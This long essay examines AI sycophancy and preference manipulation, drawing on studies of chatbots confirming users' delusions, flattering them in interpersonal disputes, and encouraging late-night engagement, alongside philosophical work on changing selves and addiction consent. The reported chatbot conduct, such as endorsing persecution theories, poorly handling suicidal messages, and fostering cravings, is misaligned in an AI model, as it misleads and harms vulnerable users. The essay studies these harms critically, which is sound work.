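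People rated the flattering advice 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Many called it objective or fair, and in one experiment flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Making the tone warmer or more machine-like didn't significantly change how people judged the quarrel. Telling them that the advice came from an AI didn't either, although they trusted it less than advice they believed a person had written. So a disclaimer or a cooler manner probably wouldn't protect Daniel.

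The experiments had no neutral adviser, so these numbers only compare a flattering bot with a critical one. This matters less for the imagined quarrels, where outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was right, and the critical bot may have made some people ready to apologize for something that wasn't their fault. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair comparison hard to design.

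Another criticism is that the human standard, popular online comments, may not represent ordinary social life, because people flatter each other too. Shaoshuai Meng makes this point in a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel, and that judgments from paid online workers led to similar results. Their choice seems right for someone seeking an outside opinion, though Daniel's friends might well have flattered him as much as the assistant did.

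### Logs from people who spiralled

A single conversation with an adviser who agrees can make a person more certain of their view and fonder of the adviser, but a closed belief takes longer to form. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The researchers developed 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior, had a language model apply them, and checked a sample by hand.

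About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Nine of the 19 people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and all 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One started out using it to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

The chatbots usually encouraged this. The paper gives two figures for the share of their messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% and more than 80%. They often restated the user's idea, extended it and told the user how important it was. They attributed grand significance to the user or the ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and they sometimes explained away contrary evidence. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they otherwise would have. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm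 or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases, and one participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

Moore and colleagues studied only people who reported harm, so these percentages don't measure how often such conversations go wrong. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model, although sycophancy and delusions also appeared with GPT-5.

The logs alone don't show whether the chatbot drove the delusions or merely echoed them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of nearly the same set of messages to study this question. In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence then fades. The paper estimates the influence's initial strength and its half-life.

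| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. After about two turns, the chatbot influenced the user more than the user influenced it. Over whole conversations, the largest cumulative influence was the chatbot's on itself; once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. On this account, even if Daniel first raised the suspicion, the assistant sustained it on evenings when he might have let it drop.

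The model fitted the logs significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that the chatbot did more than echo the user, but not proof, because events outside the chat could have affected both sides of the conversation. Mehta and colleagues point out that the decisive experiment would be unethical, because it would involve deliberately varying how a chatbot responds to people with delusions.

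### Ratings after harm

*Who's in Charge?* estimates how common such exchanges are in ordinary use, based on automated classification of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), Claude did something that could severely distort a user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

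Claude distorted reality most often through flattering agreement and rarely through outright fabrication, which supports Chandra and colleagues' warning that truthfulness isn't enough. In one group of conversations, Claude answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users built theories in which every event proved that someone was targeting them, and the theories grew as the conversations went on.

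The above-average ratings mentioned earlier were for conversations with a potential for harm. When harm seemed to have occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Thumbs-ups were well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or moral verdicts, for instance by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. But they stayed above average among users who had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money because of the belief, and most still held it.

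The study compared different conversations and didn't follow the same users over time. The low ratings also partly reflect the method, because the classifiers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret. But the high ratings for false beliefs are what one would expect from people like Daniel. If he confronts Priya and she gets angry, he can count her anger as further proof and thank the assistant for preparing him.

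### Signs of a closed belief

A belief can be unpopular and strongly held without being closed. Suppose Elena is convinced that her town's tap water contains lead, although the council and most of her neighbours disagree. She is as certain as Daniel and may be just as wrong. But if someone asks what would change her mind, she says two clean tests from a laboratory the council doesn't pay. Daniel says nothing would, or asks for something no one could provide, such as proof of what Priya is thinking.

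This question is close to the standard psychiatric definition of delusions, which Moore and colleagues quote as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Clinicians also consider how firmly a person holds the belief, how much it shapes their behaviour and how much distress it causes. An assistant cannot diagnose Daniel, but it can pay attention to how he responds to evidence.

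Probability theory provides a check. If H is the plot and E is a cold greeting from Priya, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Daniel's current confidence that she is hostile must equal the average of what it would be after each possible greeting, weighted by how likely he thinks each greeting is. Suppose he is 60% sure and thinks a cold and a warm greeting are equally likely. If a cold greeting would raise his confidence to 70%, a warm one must lower it to 50%. If he takes coldness as hostility and warmth as a cover for it, and grows surer either way, he is no longer learning from how she behaves.

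How a person treats doubters is another sign. Elena thinks the council took its samples in the wrong place, but she still has dinner with her brother, who works for the council. Daniel drops people because they doubt him, whatever their reasons. Elena also gets evidence from outside the chat, while Daniel's is mostly the assistant's readings of the same few emails, much like the user's evidence in Chandra's model. Elena sometimes asks for the best case against her view, and she gives a thumbs-up to a reply that finds a mistake in her figures.

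One answer proves little, because few people could say on the spot what would persuade them that their spouse was disloyal, and a clever person can name a test and then reject its result. How a person's answers change over time is more informative. If Daniel said in March that he would believe Priya's manager, and says in May that the manager is in on it, his belief has become harder to correct, and an assistant with a memory could notice this.

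Priya may really be plotting. These signs concern how Daniel holds his belief, and a closed belief can still be true. The signs are also not a validated test. Moore and colleagues warn that even their own codes, drawn from thousands of real messages, can't distinguish delusional conversations from others.

### Dissent and religious faith

An assistant that looks for beliefs closed to evidence might mistake dissent or religious faith for delusion. A devout woman may say that nothing could shake her trust in God, and consider this a virtue. A dissident who says the police are following her may dismiss every official denial, and be right to do so. Even psychiatrists, who have far more training and time than an assistant, have made this mistake. In the Soviet Union, they diagnosed political dissidents with schizophrenia and confined them to hospitals.

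Under researchers' definitions, a belief could also count as delusional just because most people don't share it. Mehta and colleagues' definition includes beliefs that are "highly implausible relative to shared reality", and in a hard case "shared reality" may mean whatever most people think. Their three human raters' agreement on which user messages endorsed a delusion was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Who's in Charge?* includes prophetic callings among the unfalsifiable stories that Claude wrongly treated as literal truth, though many religions teach that such callings are real.

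The best reply is that the assistant only has to avoid presenting its agreement as evidence, which it can do without deciding whether a belief is true or whether the person is ill. It cannot know whether Priya is plotting, the police are following the dissident, or God has called the devout woman, so it should not confirm any of these things. The dissident loses little from this restraint, because her evidence is as good as it was before. The devout woman also loses little if her faith rests on scripture, prayer and a congregation. Daniel loses much more, because the assistant's agreement is most of what supports his belief.

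The assistant doesn't have to treat everything a believer says the same way. It can help a devout woman write a prayer without questioning whether anyone hears it. If she says God has told her through the chat to stop taking her insulin, the assistant has reason to question the instruction, just as it would if she had found the idea in a diet book.

This reply justifies withholding confirmation, but little more. A developer who flagged Daniel's account or alerted his sister would need to be right about him, and the available definitions are too loose for that. Even withholding confirmation could be done unfairly. Models learn what sounds plausible largely from what people have written, so an assistant might question a small sect's miracles more readily than a large church's. A developer could test for this by describing the same experience in the language of several religions and comparing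 the replies.

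## Whose approval counts: the earlier, present or later self

An assistant can decline to confirm Daniel's suspicions without deciding whether to serve his earlier, present or later self, but with Ruth it has to decide. At midnight it either continues the story or stops, and whether she approves depends on when she is asked. A month ago she would have objected to the late chats, and tonight she wants another. What she will think next year depends partly on what the assistant does now.

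### Parfit's drug

The simplest answer is to add up satisfied desires, giving stronger ones more weight. On this view, the better course for Ruth is the one that satisfies more of her desires over her life. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described a case that counts against this view in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*.

Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake every morning from then on with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injection gives no pleasure and does no harm. You also get a lifetime's supply, so you will never have to wait, and the rest of your day will go on as before.

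Parfit expected most people to refuse the drug. But suppose, with invented numbers, that your wish not to become an addict has a strength of 100 and each morning's craving has a strength of 10. By the eleventh morning, the satisfied cravings outweigh the wish you gave up, and after forty years they add up to about 146,000. If we measure benefit by adding up satisfied desires, giving you the drug would benefit you more than almost anything else anyone did for you.

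Parfit's alternative is to count only global preferences, which concern your life, or a part of it, considered as a whole. The preference for a life without addiction is global, and on this view no number of satisfied desires for a morning injection outweighs it, because those desires are local. Ruth's desire for "one more story" is also local, while her desire to be someone who sleeps properly and has energy for her friends is global. Ratings and return visits record almost only local desires. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes the related point about markets that when a system helps to create the wants it satisfies, their satisfaction is weaker evidence that people are better off.

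Parfit left pleasure and harm out of his case to isolate the desire. Ruth still gets some pleasure from her chats, and she loses sleep because of them, so we can't tell from his case whether they are good for her. But the case does show that satisfying a desire isn't a benefit just because the desire is strong.

Global preferences can change too. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a man named Arneson who can take a pill that replaces what he cares about. He would be better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including how well his life satisfies his desires, and would have no false beliefs about any of it. If the pill replaced his preferences about his life as a whole, his new life would satisfy the new ones too. Parfit's alternative therefore gives a clear answer only while the person's view of their whole life stays fairly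 constant.

### The willing addict

Another approach is to ask whether a person wants to have the desire that moves them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wishes the second desire would win, but it never does. The willing addict couldn't stop either, but he is happy as he is and would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. The third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has never considered whether he wants to be moved by his craving.

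An assistant has some guidance when its user is an unwilling addict, because he has decided which of his conflicting desires he wants to act on. If Ruth types "last one, then bed" and keeps going, she sounds like him. But she may never have considered whether she approves of her desire to keep going. In that case she has no second-order approval for the assistant to find, though asking her might lead her to form it.

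The willing addict is a harder case because he approves of his craving, and the craving may have produced that approval. Suppose the assistant has spent a month telling Ruth that creative people stay up late, and she is now proud of doing so. Her pride comes from the same conversations as her craving. Asking whether she wants to be proud raises the same problem, since those conversations could have changed that wish too.

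The economist David George offers a partial answer, summarized by Carroll and colleagues, that most changes in preference affect what a person wants (first-order desires) but not what they want to want (second-order desires). Even when both change, the second-order preference can still serve as a standard if the two don't move together. In a compulsive state they often don't, so people keep wanting things they wish they didn't want. In a self-sealing state they usually do, as when Daniel suspects Priya and is also glad to be vigilant. Asking what a person wants to want is therefore a good test for Ruth as long as part of her still wants to stop, but a poor one for Daniel.

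### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI could pursue for a person whose preferences change. To see how they differ, suppose that each evening an assistant can end Ruth's chat at bedtime or let it run past midnight. Ruth always rates an early ending 0. She rates a late chat −4 before she craves it and 8 once she does. Assume for simplicity that one late chat creates the craving and one early ending removes it.

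The example lasts ten nights and begins before Ruth has formed the habit. If the assistant lets every chat run late and Ruth rates each night as it happens, the total is −4 + (9 × 8) = 68. If it ends every chat early, the total is 0.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the assistant would do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ruth's each night, about that night | Start the late chats and continue them, for a score of 68 | It rewards creating a craving |
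| Final | Ruth's at the end, about all ten nights | The same, for a score of 80 | It ignores what she thought before she changed |
| Initial | Ruth's at the start, about all ten nights | End the chats early, or continue them if she already craved them when it met her | It locks in whatever she wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts | That of the Ruth who would have developed without the assistant | End the chats early | It can't help her change for the better, and can still push people into lives they hate |
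| Constrained real-time | Ruth's each night, but only if her preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | End the chats early | It often leaves the assistant nothing useful to do |
| Myopic | Ruth's tonight, about tonight only | End the chats early, or continue them once she craves them | It feeds an existing craving and overlooks later harm |
| Privileged | That of one chosen Ruth, such as a rested and well-informed one | Whatever that Ruth prefers | Someone has to choose her |
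| Unanimous improvement | That of every Ruth she could become | End the chats early | Any one of them can block help |

Developers already choose among these objectives, though seldom deliberately. Recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues find that ordinary training on human feedback resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. If each reply counts as a separate step, the same training looks myopic. These matches are rough, partly because the feedback often comes from paid annotators rather than users.

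The real-time objective also wrongly assumes that Ruth's points are worth the same whatever mood she is in. Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example of the problem, adapted here to Ruth. Suppose she normally rates a quiet evening 5 and a flattering chat 0. Flattery makes her easier to please, so the next day she would rate a quiet evening 25 and a flattering chat 20. She prefers the quiet evening in either mood, but the assistant flatters her every night except the last, because this gets at least 20 points a night after the first, instead of 5.

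### Lock-in and Derek the poet

The initial objective can cause lock-in, in which an assistant holds a person to a preference they would otherwise have outgrown. The objective looks like a good defence against manipulation because, if only Ruth's original preferences count, the assistant seems to gain nothing by changing them.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and then trains to satisfy those wants over long conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Similarly, if Ruth already craved the late chats when her assistant first learned her preferences, and then lost interest while staying with her sister, the assistant would try to draw her back. Updating its model of her every few months might not help,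 because by the next update she would have told it again that she wants to stay up.

Lock-in can also happen when a system keeps people from trying things. In another of the paper's cases, a person plays a cooking video game with a robot partner. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences would block the way to the onions, because a player who came to enjoy handling them would deliver fewer dishes.

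The same objective can also push a person away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, about Derek, a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it and rate every further step −10. The best plan by the original Derek's preferences is still to get him writing and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes.

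Four of the eight objectives (initial, final, natural shifts and myopic) lead the assistant to push Derek into poetry. The privileged objective does too if someone picks the ambitious Derek as the judge. The real-time objective, which did so badly in Ruth's case, does not. A designer who tested only one of the two cases could easily choose an objective that fails in the other.

A good friend might still encourage Derek to try poetry, since he wants it more than anything and accepts that it may not make him happy, but would stop encouraging him after a few miserable months. An earlier self has a reasonable claim to decide what a person tries, but a weaker claim to decide how long they continue once they know what it is like. Ruth's earlier objection would therefore carry some weight but not settle the matter, because she now knows more about the chats than she did then.

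### When every self must agree

Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective in the table to avoid choosing among selves. It first rules out any plan that some possible version of the person would consider worse than the assistant doing nothing. In symbols, a plan π survives only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(nothing) for every θ

where θ is a possible state of the person and EU_θ is the total rating that the person in that state would expect to give. Among the surviving plans, the assistant picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

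This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible later Taylor would prefer the career they had chosen, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement is uncommon where a craving is involved. The Ruth from before the habit loses 4 points from every late chat, so she vetoes them all. That seems like the right result, but it depends on treating an early ending as "doing nothing". If doing nothing instead means answering whatever Ruth asks, as chat assistants usually do, the Ruth who craves the chats vetoes every early ending, and the late chats continue by default. When the selves disagree, the outcome therefore depends on what the designer has defined as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define.

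Every self the assistant could produce also has a veto, even if the assistant never produces it. If an assistant could make Ruth resent all advice, it would have to satisfy a Ruth who resents all advice. The more influence an assistant has, the more selves can block it, so the rule may stop a powerful assistant from acting even when it only intends to remind her about sleep.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is too cautious. They suggest that if none of a system's possible actions would be welcome to every self, its designers might reconsider whether to build it. That advice is sensible for a product whose only purpose is to keep people up at night, but less useful for a general assistant that also helps Ruth with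 her taxes.

### Judgments that the help has altered

Before chatbots, governments and companies faced a similar question when they began to "nudge" people, or steer their choices without removing any options. In *As Judged By Themselves* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterward.

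The proposal suits the case of Diana, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch when an AI trainer nudges her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy again she is glad of it and wants more. Most people would probably trust her later judgment over her earlier one.

Relying on the later self's approval works less well for Alice. She asked her assistant to help her eat healthily, but it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and is content. By her own judgment afterward, she is better off. Daniel would also approve afterward, saying that the assistant had opened his eyes.

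The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes this objection in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022). If a nudge works by changing a person's preferences, the manipulation may have produced their later approval. He suggests requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Alice's case fails this test because she would have been horrified at the start. But Diana's case also fails if she objects strongly enough from the couch. Carroll and colleagues require every self to agree, which extends Pettigrew's condition from a single nudge to everything an assistant does over time.

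Pettigrew has also proposed a way to decide when the selves disagree. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a person should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value:

U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + …

Here *a* is an option, each u is how much one self values it, and the weights w add up to 1. If Ruth's earlier self has weight w and her craving self has the rest, a late chat is worth

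−4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 12w

An early ending is still worth 0, so the assistant should end the chat early only if the earlier Ruth has more than two-thirds of the weight.

Pettigrew wrote about people making their own choices, and the method is riskier when an adviser can change the selves being weighed. If the craving tripled in strength, from 8 to 24, the earlier Ruth would need more than six-sevenths of the weight. A strong enough craving will outweigh her preference at any fixed weight short of all of it. An assistant that followed this rule could therefore justify more chats by making Ruth want them more, which is the same problem as in Parfit's drug example.

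A designer could rescale the ratings so that every self's strongest preference counts equally. That would stop a craving from winning by intensity alone, but it would also treat a mild annoyance as equal to a serious need. Letting the earlier Ruth exaggerate her objection to match the craving doesn't work either because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the other self can respond by adjusting its own ratings, and the ratings will rise without limit.

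Someone also has to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues warn that even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if the person reassesses them at every decision. Ruth might give her earlier self most of the weight at breakfast and very little at midnight. The method can show what a decision depends on, but it doesn't determine whether the Ruth who craves the chats deserves half the weight or almost none. The natural reason to give her less is how she came to want the chats, since the assistant helped create the craving.

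### Asking the person to reflect

Approval on reflection, the standard in Christiano's definition, doesn't fully avoid these problems, because reflection can change the judge too. Christiano therefore prefers a few hours of reflection to a very long period. In the Arbital essay, he worries that someone who thought for long enough might become convinced that they were living in a simulation, and he adds that the result of a short reflection is easier to predict.

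For Ruth and Daniel, a short reflection has the opposite weakness. It would change them little, and they are already in the state that needs judging. If Daniel sat at a desk for three hours, he would probably spend them rereading Priya's emails. A year of reflection, with new friends and a new job, might free him from the belief, but by then he would be judging as a changed person, so choosing how long someone reflects partly determines whose approval counts.

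The conditions matter as well as the length. Ruth at her kitchen table in the morning, with her sleep record in front of her and no notification in sight, is likely to judge the chats more harshly than Ruth in bed with the app open. A designer who prefers her morning judgment is favouring one self over another. In the morning she may forget how lonely her evenings are, so an assistant should also give some weight to what she says at night.

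Even careful judgments vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in, for example, their number of children, their past drinking and the years of life they stood to gain. Participants saw six of the comparisons repeatedly, over three to five sessions within up to two weeks. The 404 people in the main analysis changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

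Some of these people seemed to settle on a simpler rule, while others just varied. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a change that comes from better thinking and ignore one that comes from tiredness or inattention, but they found that choices alone are a poor way to tell the two apart. If Ruth defends the late chats on Monday and regrets them on Tuesday, she may find the question difficult rather than have two selves. An assistant would learn more by asking her on several days than by treating one thoughtful answer as final.

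### Judging how the change happened

Some researchers would judge how a preference changed instead of asking which self is right. In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), for example, Nora Ammann considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person takes an active part in it and can evaluate, redirect or resist it.

The cellist's change passes easily. She chose the lessons, knew they were meant to change her and could have quit. Ruth never decided to become someone who chats until one in the morning, and nobody told her it might happen. This explains why the two cases seem so different even though both women approve of the result, and it does so without ranking an earlier self above a later one.

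But some ordinary changes would fail a strict version of the test. People don't usually evaluate falling in love while it is happening, and new parents can't foresee how a child will change what they care about. Daniel's case raises the opposite problem. He feels that he has investigated his colleague, weighed the evidence and reached his own conclusion, so he would tell an assistant that he had taken an active part. The test has to consider what he could have resisted, which means examining whether the assistant offered him reasons he could check or kept agreeing until he stopped checking. A developer can examine that in the transcript without knowing whether Priya is plotting.

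Kanwal and Tran propose a numerical limit on influence. They compare a person's preferences with a baseline, meaning how those preferences would have developed under some reference policy. This might be minimal intervention or, for a tutoring system, an ordinary human tutor. The gap at time t is

Δ_t = d(E[θ_t], E[θ⁰_t])

where θ_t stands for the person's preferences with the assistant, θ⁰_t for their preferences under the baseline, E for an average over the ways things might go and d for a measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran set a budget B for the sum of all the gaps, and a cap δ that no single gap may exceed.

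Suppose Ruth would want 20 minutes of chat each evening under the baseline. If the assistant raises this to 60 minutes at once, the gap is 40 minutes a night, or 1,200 over thirty nights. If the assistant raises it in equal nightly steps, reaching 60 on the thirtieth night, the gap totals 620. A budget of 1,000 minutes would rule out the sudden change but not the gradual one.

Kanwal and Tran mean the cap δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap. Both versions of Ruth end up 40 minutes from the baseline, so a cap of 50 allows both and a cap of 30 forbids both. To limit speed, the cap would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one night to the next. A lasting change also uses up some of the budget every day, so a pupil who came to love the cello would eventually exhaust any fixed budget, even if the change were welcome.

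Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when a person's existing path includes something like addiction. If Ruth arrives craving late chats, and would have gone on craving them with some other app, then an assistant counts as influencing her only if it helps her stop, so a limit on influence would protect the craving. They say that intervention may be needed in such cases to preserve a person's agency, but that someone must first decide which changes count as improvements.

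They combine the influence limit with other rules, some of which would be unsafe alone. One requires the person to endorse the whole course of events according to their final preferences, so it has the same weakness as the final objective. Another limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper commitments. Frankfurt's willing addict has no such conflict, and an assistant could satisfy this rule by persuading Ruth to stop caring about sleep. The influence limit prevents this, because persuading her would change her preferences greatly.

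A further rule forbids an assistant from making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate on average. The rule suits Daniel's case because applying it doesn't require judging what he wants. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where good evidence is scarce, and nobody in the chat knows what Priya intends. Even so, an assistant that treated a forgotten email as proof of a plot would clearly risk breaking the rule.

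### The harm of holding people to their past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how an assistant could do harm by following the earlier self's wishes whenever there is doubt, even though all these worries about influence might suggest doing so.

In this model, each person has an assistant that keeps an estimate of the person's values. At every step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way toward the person's current values. The assistant's behaviour pulls the person's values back toward the estimate with strength α. Meanwhile the world changes, and the person learns from experience, which moves their values a fraction w of the way toward those that would suit present conditions.

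Suppose the suitable values move a steady distance v at each step. Leaving out friends and random exploration, which the full model includes, these rules imply that the person eventually trails behind by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

If v is 1 and w is 0.5, a person whose assistant has no pull trails by 2. With a pull of 0.2 and an estimate that updates slowly, at a λ of 0.1, the person trails by 6. Raising λ to 0.4 reduces that to 3. The assistant's pull therefore slows the user's own learning, and slows it more when the assistant is slow to update its estimate of the user.

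Usage wouldn't reveal the problem, because people in the model use an assistant more when its estimate matches their present values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. The estimate and the values can both fall behind those circumstances while usage stays high, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. They conclude that alignment of fixed strength can trap people in outdated values, and that a more adaptive kind may be better. The model assumes that assistants pull people toward their past and that some set of values suits each moment best, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how common it is.

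Deferring to the earlier self can fail a person whose circumstances have changed. The widower for whom a late chat is the best hour of the day might have said, while his wife was alive, that he never wanted to spend an evening talking to a machine. An assistant that held him to this would be applying a preference he formed when his evenings were full.

Faster updating helps the widower but not Ruth. An assistant that quickly adopts whatever she now wants will adopt the craving it helped to create, and λ doesn't distinguish changes caused by her life from changes caused by the assistant. A designer has to make that distinction by looking at the assistant's conduct. The designer can limit what the assistant does to strengthen a want without holding the user to an old one. Ruth's assistant could stop sending notifications after ten and ending its stories on cliffhangers, and then see how late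 she wants to stay up.

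## Whether people can consent to what they crave

Suppose Ruth's assistant has stopped its late notifications, but at half past midnight she asks for another story, unprompted and knowing what time it is. Her request would normally count as her decision, but it's less clear how much it should count if a craving produced it. Ethicists have argued for more than twenty years about a harder version of this problem: whether someone addicted to heroin can validly accept an offer of heroin.

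### Cynthia's dilemma

In 2002, Canadian researchers were proposing a trial that would offer free heroin to addicted people in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver. Such trials provide the drug under medical supervision to people whom other treatments have failed, and they have mostly had good results. The philosopher Louis Charland objected in an article called "Cynthia's Dilemma", after a recovering heroin user he had consulted at a local clinic. According to the Globe and Mail's *Heroin Study Violates Ethics, Academic Says* (2002), he asked how anyone addicted to heroin could voluntarily agree to a study that gives it away. His argument goes roughly like this:

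1. Consent is valid only if the person has decision-making capacity, as well as being informed and acting voluntarily.
2. Capacity requires weighing risks against benefits, and a person needs fairly stable values to do that.
3. Addiction is compulsive by nature. It changes the brain so that people overrate the drug's benefits and neglect its risks, and the drug displaces the other things they value.
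4. A person addicted to heroin therefore can't refuse it, or weigh an offer of it properly.
5. So researchers should presume that such a person can't consent, unless someone shows otherwise.

Charland didn't want to ban the trials. He thought that if they proved safe and beneficial enough, someone else might consent on the person's behalf, or researchers might accept a lower standard of capacity.

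Charland later softened this conclusion. In *A Puzzling Anomaly* (2020), he conceded that his proposal to suspend the usual presumption of capacity may have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole". He limited his doubts to a small group of people with severe addictions that treatment hasn't helped, who often have other mental disorders and live in desperate circumstances. He argued that clinicians should test these people's capacity instead of assuming it.

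### How clinicians judge capacity

The most influential account of decision-making capacity lists four abilities. For the heroin trial, they would be:

- **Understanding:** grasping the facts, such as what dose the trial offers and what the risks are.
- **Appreciation:** recognizing that the facts apply to oneself, so that an overdose could kill *me* and not only other users.
- **Reasoning:** comparing the options and their consequences in light of what one cares about.
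- **Choice:** settling on an option and communicating it.

Clinicians judge capacity for one decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to decide where to live but not whether to have an operation, or may be able to make a decision on Tuesday but not on Monday night. Clinicians presume that an adult has capacity until there is good reason to think otherwise. Neither a diagnosis nor an unwise choice is enough by itself to show that someone lacks it. For example, a patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds may have full capacity.

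The best-known test of capacity to consent is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a structured interview. It scores each ability separately and gives no total, because a serious weakness in one can matter more than strength in the rest. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues, 2016) used the research version to compare 53 people with substance use disorders with 50 people with no psychiatric condition. It found no significant difference between the groups, and most of the addicted group could consent.

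This counts against any general presumption of incapacity. Charland replied that "most" is not "all", and that the study didn't report how severe the addictions were. He knew of no other study like it, so his narrower doubt about the capacity of the worst-affected people remained untested.

### Appetite, time and purpose

In *Addiction and autonomy*, the best-known reply to Charland, the philosophers Foddy and Savulescu (2006) argue that a desire for heroin is a strong appetite, much like the desire for food or sex. In their view, only an irresistible force would take away a person's autonomy, and heroin isn't one, since many people quit without help. They add that people who approach researchers about a trial are likely to be sober, and that wanting something harmful doesn't prove a person is irrational. On this view, Ruth's request is like a request for more food. An assistant that refused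 her would have to justify the refusal by the harm to her, and couldn't claim that she wasn't free to choose.

*Pleasure and Addiction*, a response to Foddy and Savulescu, objects that addictive wanting can outlast the pleasure and take over a person's attention, which ordinary appetites seldom do, though it also warns philosophers that the neuroscience is unsettled. But even if Ruth's craving no longer depends on pleasure, that may not disqualify her request. *The Addict in Us All* argues that everyone has desires that ignore their judgment of what is good, and that addicted people can still use self-control against them. If such a desire were enough to invalidate a request, many everyday requests, such as ordering dessert, would be invalid too.

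Neil Levy, another philosopher, accepts that people with addictions choose to use drugs, but thinks they lose autonomy over time. In *Autonomy and Addiction*, he argues that autonomy depends on being able to unify one's life and pursue a single idea of what is good. A man might decide on Monday to save for a flat, spend the money on cocaine on Thursday and regret it on Friday. Each decision would be voluntary, but none of his plans would last the week. Levy's *How Addicts Lose Control* traces these reversals to cues that change the mental states behind a person's behaviour. On this view, Ruth's request tonight would be her own choice but poor evidence of what she wants for the month.

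Levy (2015), in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent*, nevertheless argues that addicted people can consent to heroin trials, because they choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances, and being invited to join a trial isn't one of them. Ruth's circumstances are less favourable, because she is making her request with the app open, at the hour when she usually gives in, for something she can have immediately.

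In *Why Do Addicts Use?* (2017), Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked as a therapist, argues that people with addictions keep some control, so their continued use needs an explanation. She explains it by the drug's value to them, the hardship in their lives and their sense of who they are. Her 2026 book, the subject of New Books Network's *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing But Cocaine?*, takes its title from experiments in which isolated rats, with little else to do, pressed a lever for cocaine until they died. If Ruth asks for a story because her evenings are empty, refusing would leave them just as empty, and an assistant would do better to find out what she wants the story for.

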